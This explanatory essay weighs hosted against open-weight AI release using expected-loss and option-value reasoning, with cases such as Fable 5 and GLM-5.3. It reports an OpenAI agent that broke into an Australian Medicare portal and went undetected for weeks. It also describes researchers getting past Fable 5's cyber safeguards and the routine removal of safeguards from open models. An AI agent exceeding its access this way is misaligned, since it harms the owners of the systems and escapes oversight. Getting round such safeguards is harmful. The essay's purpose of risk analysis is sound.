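OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which dangerous capabilities to track most closely. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (not possible in the same way with older tools), and "instantaneous or irremediable". It based these criteria partly on a framework by Meta.

The fifth criterion is broader than permanence, because an outcome can meet it by being either sudden or irremediable. A sudden blackout could satisfy it even if engineers restored the power within a week. OpenAI separates an outcome from the harms that follow it, and calls the outcome irremediable if those harms are "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate". If an attacker releases a pathogen but doctors can distribute a vaccine in time to prevent most of the deaths, the outcome is not irremediable on a literal reading, even though each death that does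 occur is permanent.

The criterion therefore has more to do with whether anyone can intervene. This fits OpenAI's stated aim of identifying risks it should prepare for in advance, which it gives in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, its announcement of the 2025 version. People have no time to react to an instantaneous harm, and no effective way to react to an irremediable one. Preparation is less urgent if a harm develops slowly and people know how to stop it.

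OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It calls the risk from self-improvement "potentially irremediable", because progress could become too fast to follow and lead to severe harms that are hard to predict. For the most dangerous level of biological capability, it warns of millions of deaths "with few available societal safeguards", which is close to calling that risk irremediable too.

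The framework covers the release of weights separately from irremediable harm, as a change in deployment that can require a new assessment of the model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI also suggests that testers fine-tune a model whose weights it plans to release, since attackers could do so too. The framework does not treat an outcome as irremediable merely because a model is open-weight.

The criteria may change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework. OpenAI said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in a document largely from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its model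 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The announcement linked to the framework's 2025 update.

In the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, the phrase "difficult or impossible to reverse" describes harm that has already happened, so it concerns more directly whether people can undo the damage. The phrase covers more than permanent harm, since a ruined power grid might qualify even if a country could rebuild it in ten years with extraordinary effort. Reversibility is only one of several considerations, and developers who sign the Code must consider its four listed risks whether or not the damage would be lasting.

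OpenAI uses thresholds based on the size of a harm when it describes how it complies with the Code and with California law. It counts as a systemic risk any foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. A fire that destroyed $2 billion worth of empty warehouses and an attack that killed sixty people would both cross the threshold, although the owners could insure the warehouses beforehand and rebuild them afterwards, while the deaths could only be prevented.

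## How the two combine in the expected loss

As the pathogen example showed, both reversible and irreversible releases can lead to either reversible or irreversible harm. The expected losses differ greatly among these four combinations.

### Four combinations

Fable 5, the Anthropic model that went offline in June 2026, combined a release the developer could reverse with harm that people could have repaired. Anthropic launched it on 9 June and received the export-control order three days later. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (The Tech Portal, 2026) reports that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

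Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws as minor and already known. The company disagreed with the order but complied the same day. CyberScoop reported that the company then negotiated for weeks with the White House and the Commerce Department. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls after eighteen days, and Anthropic restored the model.

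Anthropic said it knew of no worrying bypass that had led to harm. If somebody had used this one to break into a computer, the owner could have patched the flaw and restored the machine from a backup. Most public information about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing it down. But its main claim is that eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration, and outsiders can check this because Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) names the models.

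In the same month, an OpenAI agent did something that nobody can undo, although OpenAI could stop the agent at any time. OpenAI was running the agent internally to research medical spending, without the safeguards on its public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server.

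The government can close the hole in the portal but cannot make those files unread. The loss was still small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports the Australian defence minister's statement that the portal held only aggregated figures on healthcare use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The 2024 cyberattack on MediSecure, an Australian prescription service, caused a much larger loss of the same kind, exposing personal and health information about some 12.9 million people. If the agent had got into a database like that, the patients would have lost their privacy even if OpenAI had switched the agent off within minutes.

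OpenAI did not switch it off within minutes because the company did not know about the breach. Its security team reviewed billions of past agent runs and had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI notified the Australian agency 29 days after that.

Fraud with an open-weight model can combine an irreversible release with a reparable harm. Kapoor and colleagues include voice-cloning scams among the misuses that researchers associate with open models. Suppose a fraudster uses an open-weight model to imitate a woman's voice, phones her father and talks him into sending $5,000. His bank refunds the money a week later, so his only losses are some sleep and a week's use of the money. But the model is still on the fraudster's laptop, and its developer cannot withdraw it.

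The worst combination would be irreversible release of a model's weights followed by a pandemic that the model helped amateurs start. Nobody is known to have used a model in this way. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a published bioweapon "cookbook" would be "irreversibly proliferated" and people could exploit it indefinitely. They say the same of the weights of any model that can help people build weapons of mass destruction. They think publishing such weights may be far more dangerous than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make a bioweapon. They propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

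*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that in the tests OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b in 2025, the best open and closed models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. But an amateur who gets good answers from a model still has to do the laboratory work.

On a smaller scale, people have already done lasting harm with models that nobody can withdraw. Kapoor and colleagues describe several incidents in which people used open image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. As with a leaked medical record, deleting such a picture does not fully repair the harm. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, and users can easily get around their guardrails. Kapoor and colleagues expected misuse of models already in circulation to continue even if developers found robust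 safeguards for later ones.

### From attempted attacks to permanent loss

To compare the four combinations, we need a single calculation that includes both properties. We can start from *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which was written to make AI companies' safety thresholds comparable. For each kind of attack, it estimates the expected harm in a year by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm that a successful attack does.

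The first two numbers give the event rate, the expected number of harmful events a year while the model is available. When an attacker has to get through several stages, the chance of success is itself a product. Suppose 100 groups a year try to make a pathogen with the help of a hosted model. Each group must get through four stages, with a 10% chance of passing each one if it has passed those before. The chance of passing all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. With 100 attempts a year, the event rate is 0.01, or one event a century.

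Suppose the developer publishes the weights and attackers remove the safeguards. If this raises the chance of success at just one stage from 10% to 30%, the event rate triples to 0.03 a year. These figures, like all the rates and times in the worked example below, are invented to show how the calculation works and are not estimates of how dangerous any real model is.

Anterola and colleagues represent the same difference with a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. They set it at 1 for a model that anyone can reach through an API and lower for restricted access, and it can exceed 1 for open weights. They present their values for cyberattacks as illustrations, and they found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support any threshold.

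They also subtract the harm that would have happened without AI. The event rate should likewise reflect only marginal risk, so it should exclude any attack that would have succeeded with a textbook instead of AI.

This method gives the harm from a single year, and it treats a dollar that a bank refunds like a dollar that is gone for good. Two more factors are therefore necessary. One is exposure time, or how long the model stays available for harmful use. The other is the share of the loss that nobody can repair. The full formula is:

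**expected permanent loss = event rate × exposure time × loss per event × share that nobody can repair**

The expected loss is *λ* × *T* × *L* × *s*, where *λ* is the event rate, *T* is the exposure time in years, *L* is the average loss from one event, and *s* is a number between 0 (people can repair everything) and 1 (they can repair nothing).

### A worked example

Suppose the developer of the hosted model notices the danger and withdraws the model after half a year. The expected number of events is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or about five events for every 1,000 developers who do the same with a similar model.

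The open-weight model, by contrast, keeps adding risk for five years, until newer models overtake it. The expected number of events is 0.03 × 5 = 0.15, which is 30 times as many.

Two separate differences between the models produce this factor of 30. Weaker safeguards triple the event rate, and the lack of withdrawal makes the exposure ten times as long. The table gives the expected number of events with neither difference, with each one alone, and with both.

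| | Available for 0.5 years | Available for 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards mostly work (0.01 events a year) | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Attackers remove the safeguards (0.03 events a year) | 0.015 | 0.15 |

The hosted model is at the top left and the open-weight model at the bottom right. A hosted model belongs at the top right if its developer could withdraw it but never does. Open release is then only three times as bad as hosting, because the ability to withdraw a model doesn't shorten exposure unless the developer uses it. A hosted model whose safeguards fail completely belongs at the bottom left if the developer still withdraws it after half a year. Prompt withdrawal does more good here than working safeguards, but only because the example assumes a tenfold difference in time and a threefold difference in rate.

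The expected permanent loss also depends on the share of the loss that nobody can repair. That share is 1 for permanent harm. For the reparable harm, suppose a tenth of the loss remains after repair, including the father's lost sleep and the week without his money. The table gives the expected permanent loss as a fraction of the loss from one event.

| | Repair leaves a tenth of the loss | Nobody can repair any of the loss |
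|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, withdrawn after 0.5 years | 0.0005 | 0.005 |
| Open-weight model, available for 5 years | 0.015 | 0.15 |

If one event would kill 1,000 people, the right-hand column implies five expected deaths with the hosted model and 150 with the open-weight model. These figures are averages, and the most likely outcome by far in both cases is that no attack succeeds and nobody dies.

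The entry for a reparable harm from an open-weight model (0.015) is three times the entry for a permanent harm from a hosted one (0.005). The table uses the same loss per event in every cell, although a pandemic does vastly more damage than a phone scam. The entries therefore don't show that people should worry more about refunded fraud than about a pandemic that starts with a hosted model. To compare two different harms, we would need the size of each, and probably a different event rate as well.

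### Why the factors multiply

The factors multiply because each applies to everything the earlier ones produced. Removing the safeguards triples the number of events in each year that the model is available, so if it is available for ten times as long, the tripling applies to ten times as many years. Each of those events then causes a loss that nobody can repair. Multiplying events per year by years and by deaths per event also gives the correct unit, deaths.

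Each property therefore matters more when the other is present. In the second table, moving from reparable to permanent harm adds 0.0045 to the expected loss for the hosted model and 0.135 for the open-weight model. If their effects were additive, the increase would be the same in both rows.

The factor of 30 also does not depend on how bad an event is. The loss per event and the share that nobody can repair are the same for both models, so they cancel when we divide one expected loss by the other. This helps because estimates of loss can be very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of global cybercrime damage of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. An error of that size would change the expected loss from each model but not the ratio between them. But a developer deciding whether to publish weights also needs to know the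 absolute difference, which grows in proportion to the permanent loss. A thirtyfold difference may be unimportant when the loss is trivial, but it is important when the loss is the expected deaths from a pandemic.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four ways of releasing an AI model by their total benefits and harms to society. In its analysis, misuse is a flow of harm over time, and the impossibility of recalling the weights is a separate one-time loss. The size of that loss does not depend on how much misuse there is.

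Multiplication handles a harmless chess program better than a fixed cost for irreversibility does. The program's event rate is zero, so its expected loss is zero however many copies people have. A fixed cost would count against the program unless somebody set that cost to zero. The two approaches disagree less than this suggests, because Commey reserves the fixed cost for losses that the flow of harm leaves out. His flow already includes the persistence of ordinary misuse, since a steady flow over five years adds up to rate times time. The losses left out may include the chance to respond to dangers that nobody has thought of yet. A developer gives up that chance by publishing weights, and nobody can assign those dangers an event rate.

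Commey also discounts future harms, so a harm counts for less the later it happens. Many people would object to discounting deaths, but discounting makes little difference in this example. At 5% a year, five years of exposure count as about 4.4 years and half a year still counts as almost half a year, so the factor of 30 falls to about 27.

### Harm that can happen only once

The expected number of events is the right measure for harms that can happen again. Terminal harm, such as human extinction, can happen only once, so the right measure is instead the probability that it happens at all.

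To work out this chance, first find the chance that the event never happens. With an event rate of 0.03 a year, there is roughly a 97% chance of getting through any one year safely. The chance of getting through five years in a row is 0.97⁵, or 85.9%, which leaves a 14.1% chance of disaster. This is slightly too high, because it treats each year as a single draw, whereas the danger is present all the time. With sixty monthly draws at 0.25% each, the answer is 13.9%. As the periods get shorter still, the chance of disaster approaches

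**1 − exp(−event rate × exposure time)**

where exp(*x*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. For the hosted model, this gives 1 − exp(−0.005), or 0.5%. For the open-weight model it gives 1 − exp(−0.15), or 13.9%. Commey uses the same expression for the chance that someone without access to a model has found an adequate substitute by a given date.

The expected count for the open-weight model was 0.15. The chance of at least one event is a little lower, because the count includes second and third events, which could not happen after a terminal harm. There is about a 1% chance of two or more events in five years. For the hosted model, a second event is so unlikely that the two measures are almost identical. The ratio between the models therefore falls from 30 to about 28. It falls further when event rates are very high, because the chance can't exceed 100% however large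 the count becomes.

For terminal harm, the expected permanent loss is this chance multiplied by everything that would be lost, since nobody would be left to repair it. The 13.9% is not an estimate of the danger from a real open-weight model, because an event rate of 0.03 a year would be extraordinarily high for human extinction.

### Assumptions behind the figures

The example uses a constant event rate, which is unlikely in practice. Attackers may need months to learn what a model can do, or they may rush to try it in the first weeks. For the open-weight model, this difference in timing does not change the total. A rate of 0.06 for two years followed by 0.01 for three years also gives 0.15 expected events. Timing matters for the hosted model because withdrawal prevents only later events. If most attackers strike in the first month, withdrawing the model after six months prevents few events.

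A second assumption is that events are independent, so an event in one year does not change the estimated risk for the next. The formula for terminal harm needs this assumption, but the expected count does not. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the open-weight model can help with a terminal attack, with an event rate of 0.3 a year, and a 90% chance that it cannot help at all. The average rate is still 0.03 a year and the expected count is still 0.15, but the chance of disaster is now 10% of 1 − exp(−1.5), or 7.8%, instead of 13.9%. With the same kind of uncertainty about the hosted model, its chance of disaster stays at about 0.5%, so the open-weight model is about 16 times as likely to lead to disaster, instead of 28 times. Commey makes a similar simplification by ruling out shocks that affect several groups at once, as do Anterola and colleagues by ignoring correlations between the stages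 of an attack.

Third, the example assumes that defences do not improve during the five years. Kapoor and colleagues argue that anyone assessing the risk of a release should anticipate how defences will change in response, and that open models can help defenders, for example by finding flaws in software. If better defences halved the open-weight model's event rate every year, the expected number of events over five years would be about 0.058 instead of 0.15. The hosted model's figure would not change, because its developer withdraws it during the first year, so the factor of 30 would fall to about 12. Longer exposure would raise the factor. At constant rates, an open-weight model that stayed dangerous for 20 years would be 120 times as bad as the hosted one.

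The five years of exposure also assume that attackers have no other model to use. In Commey's baseline, well-resourced attackers who cannot use a restricted model find an adequate substitute after 1.05 years on average. Over a five-year period, publishing the weights would therefore give them at most about one extra year of access. Opportunistic attackers, who have little money or skill, might never find a substitute, so the full five years would count for them. Commey chose these values rather than measuring them, but they show that exposure time from the same release can differ between groups of attackers.

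Finally, the loss per event and the share of it that is permanent may differ between the hosted model and the open-weight model. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. Such records might help the police find an attacker before the attack is complete, or help doctors identify a pathogen sooner, so an attack with a hosted model could kill fewer people than the same attack with an open-weight model. And if repeated attacks weaken a society's ability to recover, a larger share of each later loss becomes permanent. Both effects would push the true factor above 30.

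## What the ability to withdraw a model is worth

The expected-loss calculation treated the danger of each model as known. Developers rarely know it at launch, but they can learn more in the following months. A developer that hosts a model first can respond to what it learns by withdrawing the model or publishing the weights, while one that publishes the weights first may learn the same things but has fewer ways to respond. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

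### Arrow, Fisher and Henry

The redwood forest example comes from a 1974 paper by Arrow and Fisher, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Suppose the authorities expect logging to be worth slightly more, on average, than preservation. Preservation may still be the better choice, because it is worth more than its average benefit: it lets the authorities choose again once they know how much people value the forest.

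The French economist Claude Henry reached the same conclusion in the same year, in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*. He showed that a planner who treats every uncertain future value as if it were certain to equal its average will choose the irreversible course too often. Henry called this the "irreversibility effect". It does not depend on fear of risk, so even a planner who cares only about averages should place extra value on a course that can be changed later.

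In a passage Sunstein quotes, Fisher later named three conditions for this extra credit: the future costs and benefits are uncertain, time is likely to reduce the uncertainty, and at least one of the choices is irreversible.

Sunstein turns this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators face an irreversible loss and are unsure when it will come, how large it will be or how likely it is, they should be willing to spend money or take precautions to stay flexible. He compares this to buying land that contains gold too expensive to mine, since the owner may never dig but can start if the cost falls. Similarly, if law or custom makes divorce difficult, a couple has reason to do far more before the wedding to make sure they want to marry.

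Sunstein does not say how large the payment should be, because that depends on the details. He also warns that irreversible losses are possible on every side. Cutting greenhouse gas emissions means spending money that nobody can recover, and may mean more nuclear power, which has lasting risks. Some of the benefits that people lose while an AI developer withholds a model's weights may also be impossible to recover. A developer therefore can't use the principle to decide what to do until somebody has estimated the losses on both sides.

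Sunstein describes the attitude behind the principle as "act, then learn", in contrast to "wait and learn". These phrases are confusing when applied to AI models, because he uses "act" to mean taking precautions. In climate policy, waiting means letting emissions continue, but a developer with unpublished weights takes precautions by waiting to release them.

### A two-period example

Suppose a developer has a new model that will be useful for two years. Publishing the weights adds a benefit of 5 a year, because people can adapt the model and run it on their own machines. There is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and the developer learns whether it is at the end of the first year. If it is dangerous and still open in the second year, attackers use it to do permanent harm of 80. These numbers are invented, and the benefits and harms are measured relative to hosting the model for both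 years, which scores 0.

If the developer publishes at once, it adds a benefit of 5 in each year and takes a 10% chance of losing 80, an average loss of 8. The expected result is 5 + 5 − 8 = 2, which is better than 0, so a developer that considered only these two plans would publish.

A third plan is to host the model for the first year and publish the weights only if the model turns out to be safe. This adds nothing in the first year and has a 90% chance of adding 5 in the second, so the expected result is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. Waiting is better than publishing at once, even though it gives up a year of benefits.

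Now suppose the developer could withdraw the model even after publishing the weights. It could publish at once, gain 5 in the first year, and withdraw the model if it turned out to be dangerous. The expected result would be 5 + 4.5 = 9.5.

Alternatively, suppose the release is irreversible but people can repair nine tenths of the harm, which reduces the loss from 80 to 8. Publishing at once then has an average loss of 0.8, and the expected result is 5 + 5 − 0.8 = 9.2.

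| | Publish at once | Host first, publish only if safe |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible release, permanent harm | 2 | 4.5 |
| Developer could withdraw the model, permanent harm | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| Irreversible release, mostly reparable harm | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| Developer could withdraw the model, mostly reparable harm | 9.5 | 4.5 |

Waiting is the better choice only in the first row, where the release is irreversible and the harm is permanent. The ability to withdraw an open model would be worth 5 if the harm is permanent, because it would raise the developer's best result from 4.5 to 9.5. If people can repair most of the harm, it would be worth only 0.3, raising the best result from 9.2 to 9.5. So a developer can reasonably publish weights it can never recall if people could repair most of what might go wrong.

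The size of the harm matters as well as its permanence. With a 10% chance of danger, waiting a year is better than publishing at once only if the harm is greater than 55. A permanent harm of 20 would not justify the wait, but a harm of 600 would, even if people could repair nine tenths of the damage, because the remaining harm would be 60.

The result also depends on how likely the danger is. If the harm is 80, publishing at once is the best plan when the chance of danger is below about 6.7%. Above 12.5%, publishing at once is worse than never publishing. Between these two figures, publishing at once is better on average than never publishing, but waiting is better still. In this range, a developer would make the mistake that Henry described.

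*Information and the Concept of Option Value* (1989), by the economist Michael Hanemann, explains that the option value of Arrow, Fisher and Henry is the value of information to someone who has already decided not to commit in the first period. In the example, a developer that will host the model for the first year regardless gets 4.5 if it learns the truth and 0 if it doesn't, so its option value is 4.5. But a developer that is free to choose would publish at once if it expected to learn nothing, and would get 2. Learning the truth improves its result by only 2.5, so that is the most it should pay for tests that reveal it.

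### Learning too little or too late

If the developer learns nothing during the first year, it still faces a 10% chance of danger at the start of the second. Publishing then would have an expected result of 5 − 8 = −3, and hosting throughout still scores 0. Publishing at once scores 2, so it is now the best plan. It carries the same risk as publishing a year later but adds a year of benefits. The same is true if the developer learns the truth only after the second year, when it can no longer use the information.

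In practice, a year of hosting will probably expose some dangerous models and miss others. Suppose it never flags a safe model as dangerous, and the developer publishes every model that isn't flagged. A dangerous model that is missed does a net harm of 75 in the second year, which is the harm of 80 minus the benefit of 5. If hosting exposes 80% of dangerous models, the expected value of waiting falls from 4.5 to 3. If it exposes only half, the expected value is 0.75, which is worse than publishing at once. The two plans are equally good when hosting exposes two thirds of dangerous models.

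Hosting a model may expose few of its dangers if they appear only in open use. Customers use a hosted model with its safeguards in place, so their behaviour is little evidence of what attackers could do after removing them. Tse and colleagues note that standard tests, which are based only on the model's answers, give only a lower bound on what a modified model might do. They recommend that developers attack their own models before release by training them on harmful material or editing the weights directly. This lets a developer learn about open use without publishing the model. But its staff can try only some of the changes that thousands of outsiders would make, and a danger they missed would still be discovered only after publication.

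### Information that helps after publication

Arrow, Fisher and Henry assumed that information has no value to someone who has already made an irreversible choice. This is reasonable for a redwood forest, since learning how valuable it was doesn't help much once it has been cut down. But learning that a published model is dangerous could still be useful if people can defend themselves against it.

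Suppose the harm from a dangerous open model costs 120 instead of 80, but people who know the model is dangerous can prevent all of it by spending 15 on vaccines or software patches. If nobody learns anything after the first year, publishing at once scores 10 − 12 = −2, or 10 − 15 = −5 if people pay for the defences without knowing whether they are needed, so the best plan is to host the model throughout. If everyone learns the truth after the first year, people pay for the defences only when the model is dangerous, and publishing at once scores 10 − 1.5 = 8.5. Hosting first still scores 4.5. The prospect of learning has changed the best plan from never publishing to publishing immediately, which is the opposite of the irreversibility effect.

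In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (1980), the economist Larry Epstein worked out when such reversals can happen. He considered how the value of committing a little more today depends on what people will later believe. The prospect of better information favours committing less today if a graph of this relationship curves downwards, and more if it curves upwards. If it does neither, there is no general answer.

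Alistair Ulph and David Ulph applied this to climate change in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning* (1997). They found that even a simple model of global warming does not meet Epstein's condition for committing less, and that the prospect of learning can justify higher emissions today. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, but governments that receive bad news can still cut later emissions. The irreversibility effect does hold in their model if governments that don't expect to learn more would already want to take back earlier emissions but can't.

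For AI, these exceptions mean the case for waiting is weaker when people can put a cheap defence in place after learning of the danger. Software patches may sometimes qualify, but a vaccine that takes a year to develop does not help against a pathogen that spreads in a month.

### GLM-5.3 and staged release

A staged release lets a developer learn from each step before taking the next. Z.AI, for example, moved GLM-5.3 from vetted partners to hosted access and then to published weights. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Z.AI announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. The company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and that it wanted to harden the model first. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, after the date the company had announced for them.

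All three of Fisher's conditions applied. The danger was uncertain, and Z.AI admits in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected". The company could learn more by waiting, and it spent two weeks on safety evaluation with its partners, according to deeplearning.ai's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Publication was irreversible, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI acknowledged at launch that it could not control how people modified the model once the weights were public.

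Z.AI's own figures show why it might have hesitated. On CyberGym, a test of finding security flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5, up from its predecessor GLM-5.2's 77.2 and slightly ahead of two hosted American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, its score rose from 24.4 to 54.4. Cornelißen notes that it was still behind both American models at exploiting flaws.

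A short wait can be worthwhile even if the developer learns little. At a benefit of 5 a year, the developer in the example gives up about 0.2 by publishing two weeks later. If it then publishes unless its tests have exposed a danger, the delay is worthwhile as long as the tests expose at least about 3% of dangerous models, compared with two thirds for a year's wait. A two-week delay with tests that exposed half of all dangerous models would score about 5.3, which is better than a year of hosting that exposed them all.

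However, tests have option value only if some result would lead the developer to change its plans. Z.AI promised to publish the weights when it launched the model, and ilsoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) describes their publication as keeping that promise. A public promise may make it harder for a company to act on bad test results. Z.AI and Concordia AI do state in their joint framework that a developer should suspend or postpone the release of a model that crosses a red line. A firmer approach would be to announce in advance which test results would stop publication.

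The delay could also have given maintainers time to patch their software, which would have helped even if nothing was learned about the model. Z.AI says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, of which it rated 1,097 as medium to high severity. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. Z.AI also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers using a GLM model. Suppose two weeks of patching reduced the possible harm in the example from 80 to 60. Waiting two weeks would then score about 3.8 instead of 2, even if the tests exposed no dangerous models. The patches would still work after publication, but attackers could train away any hardening of the model itself.

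Z.AI had also given up part of the option before it announced GLM-5.3, because the weights of GLM-5.2 were already public. The two models share a base model, and according to the model card, all of GLM-5.3's gains come from further training. A team with enough skill and computing power could have tried to get similar gains by training GLM-5.2 further, even if Z.AI had never published GLM-5.3. This would have been much harder than downloading the finished model, so the two-week delay still kept those gains from most attackers.

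Experts disagree about how dangerous the published model is. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.AI, and its own agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated. It cites early tests of other open-weight models, including a joint evaluation of Kimi K3 by the American and British AI safety institutes, but these are only indirect evidence about GLM-5.3.

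Z.AI kept a little influence after 28 August. Its licence requires companies that sell access to the model and have revenue above a certain threshold to pass a Z.AI security review. The model also needs at least 217 GB of memory, more than most home computers have. But Z.AI cannot withdraw the model, so anything the company learns now can affect only its later releases and its advice to others.

### Prevention, detection and repair

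The two-period example assumed that the harm comes a year after publication, which leaves time to withdraw the model. If a dangerous model instead did all of its harm as soon as it was open, even a developer that could withdraw an open model would score only 2 by publishing at once, because it would learn of the danger after the damage was done. Hosting first would still score 4.5, so the ability to withdraw an open model, which was worth 5 before, would be worth nothing. If half the harm came in each year, publishing at once with the ability to withdraw would score 5.5, and the ability would be worth 1.

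Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, prove a more general result of this kind. They work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, and their preliminary paper is dated 22 August 2026. The paper covers AI agents that take actions themselves, such as moving money. They adapt a formula that banks use for loans, and calculate an agent's expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by the severity of the harm and by how far it spreads.

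They then compare three ways to reduce the harm: preventing the action, detecting it and reversing it. For most harms, a bank could do less of one and more of another. For irreversible harm, they prove that no amount of detection or reversal can keep the worst losses within a set limit, so nothing can substitute for prevention. They reach a similar result for systems that monitor agents at work. Monitoring doesn't change the probability of an irreversible disaster, which falls only if somebody reduces the underlying danger beforehand.

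The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action, so it is not surprising that more review doesn't help. That assumption is plausible for an agent that completes an irrevocable payment in a fraction of a second, but much less plausible for a group that spends eight months trying to make a pathogen with a hosted model's help, because the developer may notice the requests and close the account before anyone is hurt. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numerical values as illustrative, so their result doesn't show how many real harms review could not intercept.

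Withdrawing a model can prevent further deaths, but it cannot undo harm that has already happened. Suppose a model leads to one attack a year on average, each attack kills 100 people, and the model would otherwise stay available for five years. Without withdrawal, the expected number of deaths is 500. If the developer withdraws the model immediately after the first attack, the expected number is about 99, so withdrawal saves about 400 people on average.

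Withdrawing a model after the first attack is far less useful when attacks are rare. At 0.01 attacks a year, the rate used for a hosted model in the earlier example, a second attack within five years is so unlikely that withdrawing the model after the first reduces expected deaths by only about 2.5%. Withdrawing it after six months because of a warning would reduce them by 90%. For a rare catastrophe, then, nearly all the value of being able to withdraw a model depends on learning of the danger before anyone has died from it. If the harm is terminal, all of the value depends on this, because there is no second event to prevent.

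## How much hosted and open release differ in practice

In the worked example, publishing the weights led to 30 times as many expected events as hosting the model. That figure depends on three assumptions: attackers who remove the safeguards triple the event rate, the developer of the hosted model gets a warning and withdraws it after half a year, and the published model adds risk for five years. There is some evidence on each assumption, but there is no public record of a catastrophic attack that a model made possible. Researchers therefore rely on indirect measures, such as how well safeguards hold up or how far a novice gets in a laboratory.

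### How far safeguards survive publication

In *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a British government body, rate the safeguards available for open-weight models and call the ratings their best guesses. They think no current safeguard can guarantee safety, although several together can meaningfully reduce the risk. Removable content filters mainly prevent accidents and stop unsophisticated users. Users can quickly and cheaply undo the existing kinds of training meant to make a model resist tampering.

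The staff put more trust in keeping harmful material out of the training data. In a study by UK AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, this was over ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defences added later, with little loss of performance. Results elsewhere are mixed. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, filtering seems to give lasting protection when it removes a whole field of science but not when it removes a niche topic, and one attempt made no difference to OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is also unclear whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

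The review concludes that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any open-weight model, so developers can at best make this expensive. That does little good once somebody shares a version with the safeguards removed. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under a label commonly used for models that no longer refuse requests.

Safeguards on hosted models fail too. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have made models harder to manipulate but that attackers still succeed at a high rate.

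Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. This suggests that being able to remove safeguards can matter a great deal when the model is all an offender needs. Making a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and skill, so removing safeguards could matter much less there.

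None of these findings gives a multiplier for the event rate. A defence that is ten times as hard to remove does not necessarily prevent nine out of ten attacks, because a determined group may remove it anyway.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Safeguards matter only if the model would be dangerous without them. In August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous gpt-oss could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. The resulting model still performed worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its safety rules require stronger safeguards.

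OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that another developer's open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities of open models but would not advance them substantially. This contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

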